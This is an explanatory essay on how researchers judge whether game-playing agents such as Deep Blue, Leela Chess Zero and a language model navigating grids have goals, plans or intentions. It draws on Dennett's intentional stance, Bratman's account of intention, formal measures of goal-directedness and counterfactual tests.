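# How researchers decide whether a game-playing agent has a plan or an intention

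## What does it mean to say that a player has a plan or an intention?

In the study of games and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that selects actions, such as a person at a chessboard, a chess program, or a neural network that steers through a maze. People who watch an agent play tend to explain its moves by their purpose, saying for example that it gave up a pawn to open a line or turned left to reach the exit. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have developed several ways to check such explanations. Some use only the moves, and others examine the mechanism that produces them. A chess move from 1997 shows how such an explanation can go wrong.

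### The rook move

On 3 May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played the first of six games against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. By move 44 the computer, playing Black, was losing. It could have prolonged the game by moving a rook to f5 to give check. Instead it moved the rook to d1, which achieved nothing useful. Kasparov pushed a pawn to g7 and the IBM team resigned.

The statistician Nate Silver made the move famous in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). According to Silver, whom a reader quotes on the chessgames.com page *Deep Blue (Computer)*, Kasparov took the strange move for a sign of "superior intelligence", but it came from a bug. Kasparov's interpretation is not absurd, because a machine that had followed the check far enough to find it hopeless would have no reason to prefer it. The grandmaster John Nunn followed the check as far as move 60 in his 1997 notes.

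The bug is the best-supported part of this story. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, described it to Silver and again to Foo (2014) in the radio piece *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. He said the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, then switched at the last second. His colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu reported the same fault in his memoir *Behind Deep Blue*. According to Hsu, the bug involved the handling of the clock and had already made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn in a training game, and a team member fixed it that night. In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, an online discussion among chess programmers, Hyatt dismissed the idea of a random move as nonsense, but withdrew the objection after another participant quoted Hsu's pages. The engineers' accounts do not fully match Silver's, in which the program could not select a move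 and fell back on a deliberate fail-safe, but both engineers agree that there was no chess reason for the move.

It is less certain what Kasparov's side made of the move. Campbell had only heard that they stayed up analysing it. Friedel (2014), who had been on Kasparov's team, responded notably coolly in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*. He repeated Silver's remark that the move was so bad that Kasparov thought it was good, then invited readers to judge for themselves.

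The further claim that the misreading cost Kasparov the match is speculation. Campbell calls it his theory. Boyd (2015) asserts that the move clearly had an impact, but Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard, with Kasparov's permission, relayed to Foo the reply that this was ridiculous. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Schaeffer and Plaat's report on the match, describes Kasparov as exuberant after game one and quotes him calling game two decisive. Some retellings also confuse two moves. Finley places the mysterious move in either game one or game two, "depending on who's telling the story", and applies a grandmaster's praise for a refined defensive move to it. That praise fits Deep Blue's bishop move in game two, which did not result from a bug.

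### Four claims in one remark

That bishop move is a good specimen, because so many people saw a purpose in it. At move 37 of game two Kasparov expected Deep Blue to play its queen to b6 and win material. It played a bishop to e4 instead, and Nunn's notes describe the effect: Black's one chance of counterplay was gone. Suppose that a spectator says, "It put the bishop there to stop Black's counterplay." The spectator might be making any of these claims:

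- Deep Blue's play tends to leave opponents without counterplay.
- Stopping counterplay is a goal of Deep Blue's, so that its choices aim at that outcome and would change if the way to it changed.
- Deep Blue chose this particular move for the sake of that outcome.
- Deep Blue worked out a sequence of moves that leads there.

These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true where another is false. For example, a noughts-and-crosses program that always fills the first empty square, reading from the top left, will often complete the top row against careless opponents. It has a tendency to complete that row, but it isn't aiming to win, because when an opponent blocks the row, the program still fills the next empty square regardless of where it could now make a winning line.

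An agent can also have a goal that a given move does not serve. Deep Blue's moves in game one generally aimed at the best available result, but the rook move did not, if Campbell and Hsu are right. *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE*, an account of the earlier 1996 match, reports Hsu's explanation that when two moves scored equally, the machine played whichever it found first. In such cases, the machine had no chess reason for choosing one move over the other.

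A player can also act for the sake of an outcome without working out how to reach it. According to the same account, the 1996 machine retrieved its endgame play from read-only memory when five pieces were left on the board. A stored move can be selected because it wins even though the machine explores no line of play, since somebody did that exploring years earlier.

The rook move is the reverse case. On Campbell's account, the machine had been computing a way to hold out longer, but the sequence it worked out did not produce the move it played. It therefore helps to reserve "plan" for a sequence of future actions that helps determine the present one, which excludes a line of play that a program computes but does not use. An "intention" is a goal, or a means to a goal, that the agent chooses an action to achieve, rather than a side effect it only foresees.

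### Intention as commitment

People usually mean something richer when they speak of their own intentions. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the standard account of this richer sense in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argued that an intention is a commitment that shapes later thinking, rather than just a strong desire combined with a belief about how to satisfy it.

Someone decides on Monday to fly to Boston on Friday. Her intention persists, so she still has it on Thursday unless something disturbs it. She must also work out in time how to reach the airport, or else give up the trip, a requirement Bratman calls means-end coherence. She rules out options that conflict with the trip and reconsiders only if something important changes, not whenever she thinks of a slightly nicer way to spend Friday. Bratman argues that people need some questions to stay settled because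 they have limited time to deliberate and have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

A program that recomputes everything at each move mostly lacks this persistence, although it can appear to have it. It might attack the same weak pawn for ten moves because the pawn is still weak and each new calculation scores positions in the same way, but an observer will suspect that it has resolved to keep attacking. If a marginally better target appeared halfway through, a player with Bratman's kind of commitment would often carry on with the original attack, whereas the program would switch at once. Programs commonly store results from earlier calculations to save work, but a stored score does not commit them to any later move.

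Deep Blue's log for the bishop move, which Hyatt reproduces, lists the continuation that the machine expected, beginning with a Black rook going to b8. Kasparov exchanged rooks on a2 instead. Deep Blue then only had to calculate the new position, because it had never adopted a plan that it would need to abandon.

Means-end coherence still applies in a reduced form, within a single calculation. Each move in the expected line must be legal in the position the earlier moves create, and the whole line must lead to the result that gives the first move its score. But no requirement carries over to the next turn. Nothing limits reconsideration either, since the clock restricts how long the program calculates, not whether it starts again. Schaeffer and Plaat complained of "indecisive, planless-play" by Deep Blue in game four, and one might expect some dithering from a player that settles nothing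 in advance.

So Deep Blue lacked intentions in Bratman's full sense, but it could still choose a move to bring about an outcome, and presumably did on most moves. Other designs may come closer to his account. A neural network whose memory lasts from one move to the next could in principle store an unfinished plan.

### How a program comes to choose a move

Deep Blue chose its moves by explicitly searching future positions, move by move and reply by reply. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list among the reasons for its success a massively parallel design, search extensions that follow selected lines deeper, and a complex evaluation function, the formula that scores a position. In a simplified example, move A leads to a score of +5 if the opponent replies badly and −3 if they reply well, while move B leads to +1 or +2. The program scores each move by the opponent's best reply, so A is worth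 −3 and B is worth +1, and it plays B.

The bishop move came about in much this way. According to the log, the queen move scored 55 on the machine's own scale at depth ten of the search. One level deeper, its score dropped to 32, and the bishop move, at 37, replaced it. Kasparov saw "a very human sense of danger" in the refusal of quick gains. Schaeffer and Plaat, like Hyatt, attribute it to a search that went deep enough to find the drawback.

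Deep Blue's team built their chess knowledge into the evaluation function, with a grandmaster's help. Many later players instead learn by reinforcement learning. The program acts and receives a *reward*, a number that measures success, such as +1 for a won game and −1 for a lost one. Training then adjusts the program so that choices that led to reward become more likely. Although reward shaped the trained agent, it does not follow that the agent's goal is reward, or even winning.

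Training usually adjusts a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units. A *policy network* assigns a probability to each available move in a position, for example 60 per cent to a knight capture, 30 per cent to a king move, and the remaining 10 per cent spread over the other moves. A *value estimate* is a single number that predicts how the game will turn out. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, a position that the player wins nine times in ten and otherwise loses has a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Some programs combine such networks with search. Others play the move the policy network rates most probable, with no search outside the network, and it is an open question whether anything like look-ahead happens inside it.

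To find out, researchers examine *activations*, the numbers that the network's units produce as it processes a position. One unit's activation might be near 0.9 whenever the king is in check and near zero otherwise. A single unit rarely holds the relevant information so clearly, so researchers train a *probe*, a small model that reads a chosen quantity from many activations together. They might record activations for ten thousand mazes, train the probe to predict which corner holds the exit, and test it on mazes it was not trained on. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but this does not show that the network uses it.

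To test whether activations affect what an agent does, researchers use an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the activations. They leave the maze unchanged, with the exit on the right, and overwrite the activations with values that normally occur when the exit is on the left. If the agent now turns left, those activations help to steer it.

### Why games make good test cases

Chess moves are easier to study in this way than ordinary conduct, which nobody can rerun, because researchers can recreate a position decades later. Hyatt gave the position before the bishop move to his own program, Crafty, on more recent hardware. Crafty also preferred the queen move at first, then switched to the bishop move within about half a minute. This is decent evidence that the choice didn't require the human help Kasparov had suspected.

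Exact rules also let researchers edit a position. If Deep Blue played its bishop to e4 to hold back a Black pawn, removing the pawn should remove the reason for the move and perhaps change it. Researchers can also often compute good play, and can do so completely in small endgames, which lets them distinguish an odd but purposeful move from a mistake. But a strong move usually serves several ends at once, so a player who wants to win material, one who wants safety and one who merely copies experts may all choose it.

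### Evidence from moves and evidence from inside

Behavioural evidence consists of the moves that an agent makes, including its moves in altered positions. It can establish a tendency simply by accumulation. With well-chosen alterations it can also support the claim that an agent has a goal, and that it made a certain move for that goal's sake. Repetition would have helped with the rook move. Had Kasparov's team been able to give Deep Blue the same position many times, under the same clock conditions, a move grounded in deep calculation should have kept coming back, and an accident should not. (Some variation would have meant little, since Deep Blue's processors worked in parallel and did not always reach their answers in the same order.)

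Moves reveal much less about how an agent chose them. A player that calculates and one that looks up stored answers could make the same move in every position anyone tests. Observers assume competence instead, which can mislead them. Kasparov resigned game two against Deep Blue in a position he could have drawn because, according to Greengard, he thought a computer would never allow such an escape. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by assuming that it acts rationally on its beliefs and desires. The prediction failed here because the drawing line ran a little deeper than Deep Blue's search.

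Internal evidence comes from the agent's activations, its weights (the fixed settings that training leaves behind) or the record of its search. It can show whether the agent computed a sequence, and an intervention can show whether that computation affected the move. However, researchers can work out what a pattern in the activations stands for only by relating it to positions and moves. Internal evidence may also be unavailable. Kasparov asked for Deep Blue's logs, but according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, IBM withheld them until it had decommissioned the machine. During the match he had only the moves, and he could not tell from those whether a long calculation or a fault in the handling of the clock had put a rook on d1.

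## When does predicting a player as a goal-seeker justify calling it one?

Kasparov resigned a drawn position against Deep Blue because he assumed it had calculated well. He was wrong, but an opponent who cannot see inside a chess computer has little other basis for predicting its moves. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) starts from this problem and distinguishes three ways to predict the computer's next move.

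### Three ways to predict a chess computer

An observer who takes the *physical stance* predicts what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle she could trace the signals through every circuit to find its move, though Dennett thought the labour would be pointless. People mostly use this stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged computer won't reply. From the *design stance*, she ignores the hardware and assumes that each part does its job. If she has the program, she can work through its instructions by hand to find its move. From the *intentional stance*, she also assumes that the design is good. She works out the most rational move, given the machine's goals, the rules of chess and the information it has, and predicts that move.

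According to Dennett, the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. Opponents had to rely on the intentional stance, which worked often enough to be useful. It fails wherever the design has a flaw, and nobody can foresee those failures from within that stance. Dennett also wrote that after a failure, people first revise their view of what the system knows or wants, and only later doubt that it is rational. Kasparov's reading of the rook move, if Silver reported it correctly, followed this pattern.

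In 1971 Dennett claimed only that treating a chess computer as having beliefs and desires works as a way to predict it. He did not say that it really has them, and he pointed out that the prediction is the same if one speaks of an information store and goal specifications instead. He went further in his later essay "True Believers". As jbkjr (2021) summarises it in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Dennett holds that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but that only someone who uses this predictive strategy can discern it and only the strategy's success can confirm it. On this view, a chess program wants to win if assuming so predicts its moves reliably, and there is no further fact about its desires to discover.

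### A preference that nobody wrote down

Dennett's "A Cure for the Common Code?" describes a chess programmer who criticised a rival's program by saying that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark helps an opponent predict the program's play, but the program contains no rule for early queen moves and no representation of them. Chandler's *On Being Inexplicit* (2000) reports the philosopher Robert Cummins's explanation of how this could happen. Suppose the program favours aggressive moves and also favours moving its less valuable pieces first. Early in the game those pieces can seldom make aggressive moves, so the queen tends to come out.

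The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that a belief or desire must be an internal state that has content and helps to cause behaviour. Chandler quotes his slogan, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". Fodor allowed that people talk more loosely than this, just as they call all sorts of impure liquids "water" although H₂O is what quenches thirst. On this view, saying that the program wants its queen out would also be loose talk and would explain nothing. Dennett replied that plenty of useful descriptions pick out no internal sentence, as when a pocket calculator follows the rules of arithmetic without consulting a statement of them.

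Chandler tries to defend the claim that the program has a desire by appealing to function. On this account, a system tacitly desires an outcome if it has a trait whose function is to bring that outcome about. This fits a fungus that traps worms better than it fits the chess program. Bringing the queen out early is usually a weakness, because the opponent gains time by attacking it, so it is unlikely that anyone designed the program to do this.

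Cummins's mechanism suggests that the program only tends to bring its queen out and doesn't aim to, because it would play an aggressive pawn move instead if an early position offered one. Someone who had seen only ordinary openings could not tell the difference, since both descriptions predict the same moves there. Researchers can now also investigate whether neural chess programs such as Leela Chess Zero meet Fodor's demand for an internal representation, by looking inside them for representations of future moves.

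### A player that looks everything up

Ned Block gave another argument against relying on behaviour in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). He imagined a machine that converses by looking up each reply in an enormous list of sensible conversations its programmers worked out beforehand. It behaves just like an intelligent speaker, but Block thought all the intelligence belonged to the programmers. A chess version would store one good move for every position and play it without calculating anything.

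Dennett replies that a player that looks up every move in a table could not exist. The number of entries grows explosively as conversations or games get longer, and Claude Shannon's classic estimate for chess is about 10⁴³ positions. An observer who meets a strong player can therefore safely infer that it does something cleverer than that. This is a good reply for whole games of chess, but it doesn't help with small endgames, where such tables exist and Deep Blue's 1996 predecessor used them.

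Dennett's 1971 paper suggests a different reply. He wrote that people treat chess computers as intentional systems regardless of their origin or what they are made of, and Block's table would qualify on the same terms. If its moves lead to wins from every position, an opponent does well to predict that it will play to win. It seems right to say the table has a goal, since a different position retrieves a different move that still wins, but it has no plan. Block's example is a good objection to inferring calculation from success, and a much weaker one to the claim that the player has a goal.

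### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They compared two kinds of description, leaving out the design stance. A *device* description states directly which output follows which input. An *agent* description states a goal and leaves the observer to work out which actions serve it. Their example of a system that suits an agent description is the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo. Without any search, the network merely reacts to the board. But a mechanical description of it is a vast list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

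The comparison rests on *likelihood*, the probability that a description gives to the moves that the observer actually saw. Let D be the average likelihood over all the device descriptions that she considers, each weighted by how plausible she found it beforehand. Let G be the same average over all the goals that she considers. If she starts out undecided between the two kinds, Bayes' rule gives the revised probability:

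P(agent | moves) = G / (G + D)

Orseau and colleagues tested this in a grid world, where a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. A device in this world reacts only to the kind of square in front of it and its own last move. With six kinds of square and four possible moves, it can face 24 situations. It has four possible responses to each, so there are 4²⁴, or over 10¹⁴, possible rules. The candidate goals are the four balloons.

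A short path shows how the numbers arise. Suppose the triangle starts in the bottom-left corner of a large open room, facing right. A red balloon is three squares to the right and two squares up. The triangle moves right three times, then up twice, and reaches the balloon.

In one model, the triangle takes a shortest route to the red balloon, chooses evenly between equally short routes, and errs one time in ten. For the first three moves, right and up are equally good, so each has a probability of 0.45. After that only up is good, with a probability of 0.9. In a rival model, the triangle goes straight on until it meets a wall and then turns left, again with one error in ten, spread over the other three directions. This model gives four of the five moves a probability of 0.9. The other move gets only 0.1/3, or about 0.033, because the triangle turned up in open space instead of going straight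 on.

Goal-seeking: 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.074

Wall-following: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.033 × 0.9 ≈ 0.022

After three moves, the ratio was eight to one in favor of wall-following. The turn reversed that, and the final ratio is about 3.4 to 1 in favor of goal-seeking, a probability of 0.77.

Suppose three more balloons hang along the left-hand wall, and the observer didn't know beforehand which balloon might matter. The path is a very odd way to reach any of those three, so they add almost nothing to G, which falls from 0.074 to about a quarter of that, 0.018. Wall-following now scores slightly higher, but the comparison is unfair because the observer didn't know the wall-following rule beforehand either.

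The full method spreads the bets on both sides, by averaging over all rules and all error rates. If a situation arises n times, and the triangle responds with its four possible moves n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times, that situation contributes this factor to D:

3! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! / (n + 3)!

When the triangle was facing right with open floor ahead, it went right three times and up once, which gives 1/140. When it had just moved up and the balloon was ahead, it went up once, which gives 1/4. Multiplying these gives D = 1/560. For G, averaging over error rates gives a factor of 1/6 for five moves without an error. Each of the three ties halves this, and the choice among four balloons divides it by four, so G is about 1/192. The ratio again favors goal-seeking, by about three to one.

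Orseau and colleagues applied the full calculation to longer paths. The values below are negative natural logarithms of the likelihoods, so a lower value means a better fit. A gap of 6.85, as for the direct route, means the path was about 940 times more probable under one description than under the other.

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
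| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, and the agent description still did better than the device description, so the method doesn't require a competent player. The change of balloon is a bigger problem for the method, because the verdict depended on what the observer was willing to count as an agent. The agent description scored 30.3 under a model that lets agents change their goals, but with fixed goals it scored 92.1 and did worse than the device description.

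The random path shows another weakness of the formula, which is that it only compares the two descriptions with each other. It gave a probability of 0.92 that the triangle was a device, even though both descriptions predicted the path worse than a model that gives each direction a probability of one quarter, which scores 100 × ln 4, or 138.6.

### A score for goal-directedness

A comparison with chance can catch cases like this. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, asked how much better a hypothesis about a player's goal predicts its choices than a random guess does. They call their measure maximum-entropy goal-directedness. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and it comes in because the hypothesis has to say something about mistakes. For each level of success that the player could achieve, they take the most random way of choosing that achieves it, which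 avoids assuming anything further about the player. For a single decision, the resulting model gives each action a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of the action)

Here *utility* is a number that says how good an outcome is for the supposed goal, and β says how reliably the player pursues it. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows the model almost always picks the best action. The score uses whichever β predicts the player best:

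score = maximum over β of the average of [ln(model's probability for the chosen action) − ln(1/number of actions)]

If there are several decisions, the score adds up their contributions.

In one example, a mouse goes left or right, with cheese on one side. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and utility is +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The best β is ln 2, which gives a correct turn a probability of 0.8 under the model. The average log-probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting each turn as a coin toss would give ln ½ = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

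MacDermott and colleagues' measure counts a mouse that always runs away from something as just as goal-directed as one that always runs toward it. This is because β, which sets how strongly the player is predicted to favor higher utility, can be negative. They mention that a minus sign could be added to the score to distinguish avoidance from pursuit. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because β halves to compensate. A player scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect.

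Researchers tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where the agent must get from the top left to the top right. A cliff runs along the top row, and wind sometimes blows the agent a square upwards. With a goal of one square, the optimal policy scored 37.8. When the goal was enlarged to two, three and four squares, optimal play scored 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. The general fall makes sense, since reaching a goal that is hard to miss is weak evidence of aiming at it.

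The researchers also had a program search for the utility function that gave the highest score. The scores it found stayed between 32.1 and 35.4 regardless of the goal's size, because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal predicted this better than the official one. The search can miss the best function, which is presumably why the score for the one-square goal was only 34.3.

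Occasional random moves lowered the score by a surprising amount. A policy that moved at random one time in ten scored only 2.4 on the true reward, probably because the model predicts mistakes mainly where they do little harm, whereas random moves also take the player off cliffs. A player could therefore be strongly directed at a goal and still get a low score because it makes mistakes the model doesn't predict.

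Chance is also a weak baseline. If the supposed goal were to stay near walls, a wall-following device would easily beat chance, and the score would not show that a simple reaction predicts the path just as well. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) propose a ratio instead. It compares the probability of getting a policy by drawing a reward function at random and taking a near-optimal policy for it with the probability of getting that policy by drawing one at random. They estimate the ratio with a trained classifier. In small artificial problems, the most informative feature was whether the policy stayed in a state or moved on, which is some evidence but falls far short of identifying anything a player wants.

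### What the observer contributes

All these scores depend on which goals, rules and variables the observer considers. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that every system with inputs and outputs can be interpreted as pursuing some goal with perfect rationality. If the system is deterministic, it can even be interpreted so that its actual behaviour is the only rational behaviour. Under that interpretation, the system believes that any other action would permanently ruin its chances. For example, the noughts-and-crosses program that fills the first empty square can be interpreted as a flawless player that believes it has no chance unless it fills that square.

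Requiring consistency from move to move doesn't eliminate such readings for ideally rational players, because an observer can always update an acceptable reading into another acceptable one after each step, as McGregor and colleagues also show. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, and contrast their position with that of Orseau and colleagues.

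The theorem rules out testing only whether some goal fits a player's moves. It is a weaker objection to testing whether a goal predicts those moves more simply than rival explanations do. Describing the strange belief attributed to the noughts-and-crosses program requires stating its rule for filling squares, so attributing a goal to the program makes the prediction no simpler. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework cannot yet distinguish better interpretations from worse ones, and they suspect that considering players' limited resources may provide a way to do so.

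It is hard to decide how heavily to penalize longer descriptions. In their general version, Orseau and colleagues give each description a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of length. But a sufficiently rich language for devices can also express a planner, so any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding a fixed number of bits. They consider penalizing devices for computing time as well. Because this scheme doesn't penalize agents for the time they spend planning, almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the length penalty on goals, though no observation shows that double is the right amount.

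Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the problem is general. They adopt a definition on which an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to what it encounters. They argue that the observer has to make a choice before applying each condition. For instance, it isn't obvious whether Deep Blue includes the engineers who repaired its program between games. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° fits the goal of setting it to 20°. They call such a set of choices a reference frame and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to one.

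Agency can be relative to a frame without being a matter of taste. Speed is relative to a frame too, and two people who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. It matters, then, whether there are good reasons to prefer some frames over others. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible criterion, but they don't work it out.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more pessimistic in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their weaker objections to MacDermott and colleagues is that a mouse that wants cheese is indistinguishable from one that wanders if there is no cheese in the grid, or if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The measure gives zero in such cases, which is reasonable if one reads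 it as the amount of evidence for a goal, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend. Zero then means that the mouse had no chance to show what it wanted.

They also imagine two mice that move at the same time and try to anticipate each other, so each one's choice depends on the other's. Existing methods for such cases become unmanageable as the number of options grows. Chess is easier to analyze because players take turns and see the whole board, and an observer can treat a fixed opponent as part of the environment. But the observer must then assume something about how that opponent plays, and Kasparov's two errors about Deep Blue suggest that such assumptions can be wrong.

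The objection about granularity is harder to answer, because the same behaviour can fit both broad and narrow goals. A mouse that goes for the cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. A chess program might aim to win, or to win within 40 moves, and in many games both goals would lead to the same moves. We could choose plain winning because it is the shorter description, but that is a rule for choosing descriptions, and the moves fit both goals equally well.

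MacDermott and colleagues admit a related difficulty in choosing which variables the supposed goal can refer to. If the observer includes the player's own actions, every deterministic player gets the maximum score. If she leaves out the variable the player cares about, the score can be misleadingly low.

Relative predictive gain therefore answers the claim that goal attribution is arbitrary, provided that the observer states in advance which rival methods of prediction she will compare and how she will weigh the effort each requires. Anyone can then check the gain. But it cannot settle the question for all observers at once. In comments on jbkjr's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of Martians who can predict every human move from physics and so gain nothing from talk of human goals. On jbkjr's reading of Dennett, the patterns that make such talk work are still in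 the behaviour, whether or not a given observer uses them.

Shah's main worry is that even if the intentional stance has predicted a system well in every situation so far, we may have no reason to expect it to keep doing so in new kinds of situations. jbkjr replied that one can require a model to predict in new situations too, but agreed that doing this well takes further assumptions about how the system works. Measures of past behaviour have the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ on the first move and so spend their time in different parts of the environment.

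The triangle's five moves have the same limitation. They favoured the goal-seeking model, with the red balloon as the goal, over the wall-following rule by about three to one, but the balloon was in only one place. If someone moves the balloon to the left-hand wall and returns the triangle to its corner, the goal-seeking model predicts that the triangle will go straight up, and the wall-following rule predicts that it will go right as before.

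## What do changed positions reveal about a player's goal?

Moving the balloon is one example of a general method. An observer states what she thinks the player's goal is, works out which move the player would make in an altered position (a *counterfactual position*) if she is right, and then runs the player there. She should write down her prediction before she sees the move because, as McGregor and colleagues proved, she can always find some goal that fits the move afterwards.

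A small experiment in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) shows how intervening can reveal what watching alone can't. A red agent and a blue agent stand in a corridor and always step the same way, left or right. One leads and the other copies, but nobody can tell which from their steps, because the steps would match in either case. The analyst therefore forces the red agent to go left. If blue goes right, blue is probably the leader, and if blue goes left too, red probably is.

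### A knight that goes to d5

Suppose a program plays White, with a king on g1, a knight on e3 and pawns on b3, c4, e4, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a bishop on e7 and pawns on c5, d6, e5, f7, g7 and h7. The program moves its knight to d5, in the centre. No black pawn attacks it there, and Black's bishop can't attack it because it moves only on dark squares.

One explanation is that the program's goal is to have a knight on d5. It would then take the shortest route that doesn't lose the knight, and leave the knight there. Another is that it follows a fixed routine of moving a knight from e3 to d5 whenever that is legal. Or it might react to a local pattern by moving a knight to any free square within reach that two of its own pawns guard, as the pawns on c4 and e4 guard d5. To make the predictions definite, the last two explanations also assume that the program moves its king whenever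 the routine or the pattern rule doesn't apply.

| Altered position | It wants a knight on d5 | It follows a fixed routine | It reacts to a local pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black's bishop is on f8 instead of e7 | Knight to d5 | Knight to d5 | Knight to d5 |
| Black's c-pawn is on c6 instead of c5 and can capture on d5 | Some other move | Knight to d5 | Knight to d5 |
| The knight is on f1, and White's f-pawn is on e3, in its way | Knight to d2 or g3, to start a detour | King move | King move |
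| The knight is on f1, and a second white knight is already on d5 | Leaves both knights alone | King move | Knight from f1 to g3 |

All four positions could arise in a real game. Neither king is in check, and the only pawn that has left its original file is the one on e3, which must have captured something there. The knight can still reach d5 in four moves when e3 is occupied, for example through d2, b1 and c3.

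Under all three accounts, moving the bishop from e7 to f8 should make no difference, so this test can't distinguish between them, but it could refute all three. A knight on d5 attacks a bishop on e7 but not one on f8. If the program no longer moves its knight to d5 once the bishop is on f8, it was probably targeting the bishop.

Putting the pawn on c6 separates the goal from both rules, since a knight that jumps to d5 is then lost for a pawn. The position with a second knight is harder to interpret because it differs from the original in two ways, so it needs a control with the first knight on f1 and d5 empty. In that control, the goal predicts a move to e3, on the way to d5, while the pattern rule still predicts g3, which the pawns on f2 and h2 guard. If the program moves to e3 in the control but doesn't move either knight when d5 is occupied, that is decent evidence that it stops because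 it has reached its goal.

Reflecting the position left to right shows that "it wants that square" was ambiguous. Neither side can castle, so the mirrored position is the same game, with the knight on d3 and the well-guarded square on e5. If the program now moves the knight to e5, its goal was whatever made d5 a good square, not d5 itself. But the reflection cannot distinguish that goal from the pattern rule, because the pattern moves with the pawns.

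### Changes that should make no difference

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran tests of both kinds on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model received a grid with walls, written as text, and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The researchers reflected, rotated and transposed 300 such grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance, so the model doesn't seem to rely on a particular layout.

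The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Without the door the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted steps went towards it. A player that wanted only the goal square would not be drawn to the key. Assuming that the model wants the goal square therefore predicts its moves well but not perfectly, and the errors tend to be moves towards the key.

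Chess allows stricter tests, because its rules make some positions exactly equivalent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which combines a neural network with a search of future positions. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They used four checks:

- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
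- Playing the move that Leela itself recommends should hardly change it either.
- Mirroring the position, so that White gets Black's set-up and Black gets White's, should leave the evaluation the same for the player to move.
- Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing.

The table gives the share of positions in which two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

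| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Board symmetries | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |

In the symmetry check, evaluations differed by more than 0.5, half the distance from a draw to a win, for about 180 of the 200,000 positions. This check was harsher than the others because Fluri and colleagues used randomly generated positions without pawns, which are rare in master games, and recorded the largest disagreement among several versions of each board. But serious failures also occurred in real games. In one master game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning. After the move, the estimate fell to zero because the move allowed checkmate.

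Leela can have the same goal on both sides of the board and still evaluate mirrored positions differently, because an evaluation is only an estimate of how the game will go. As Fluri and colleagues say, a violation shows that at least one evaluation is mistaken, but not which. When they let Leela search eight times as many positions, the failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. We would expect this if the errors lay in the calculation, since a longer search doesn't change what counts as winning. The checks also compare scores rather than choices. If a reflection lowered the score of every available move by the same amount, Leela would still choose the mirror image of its original move.

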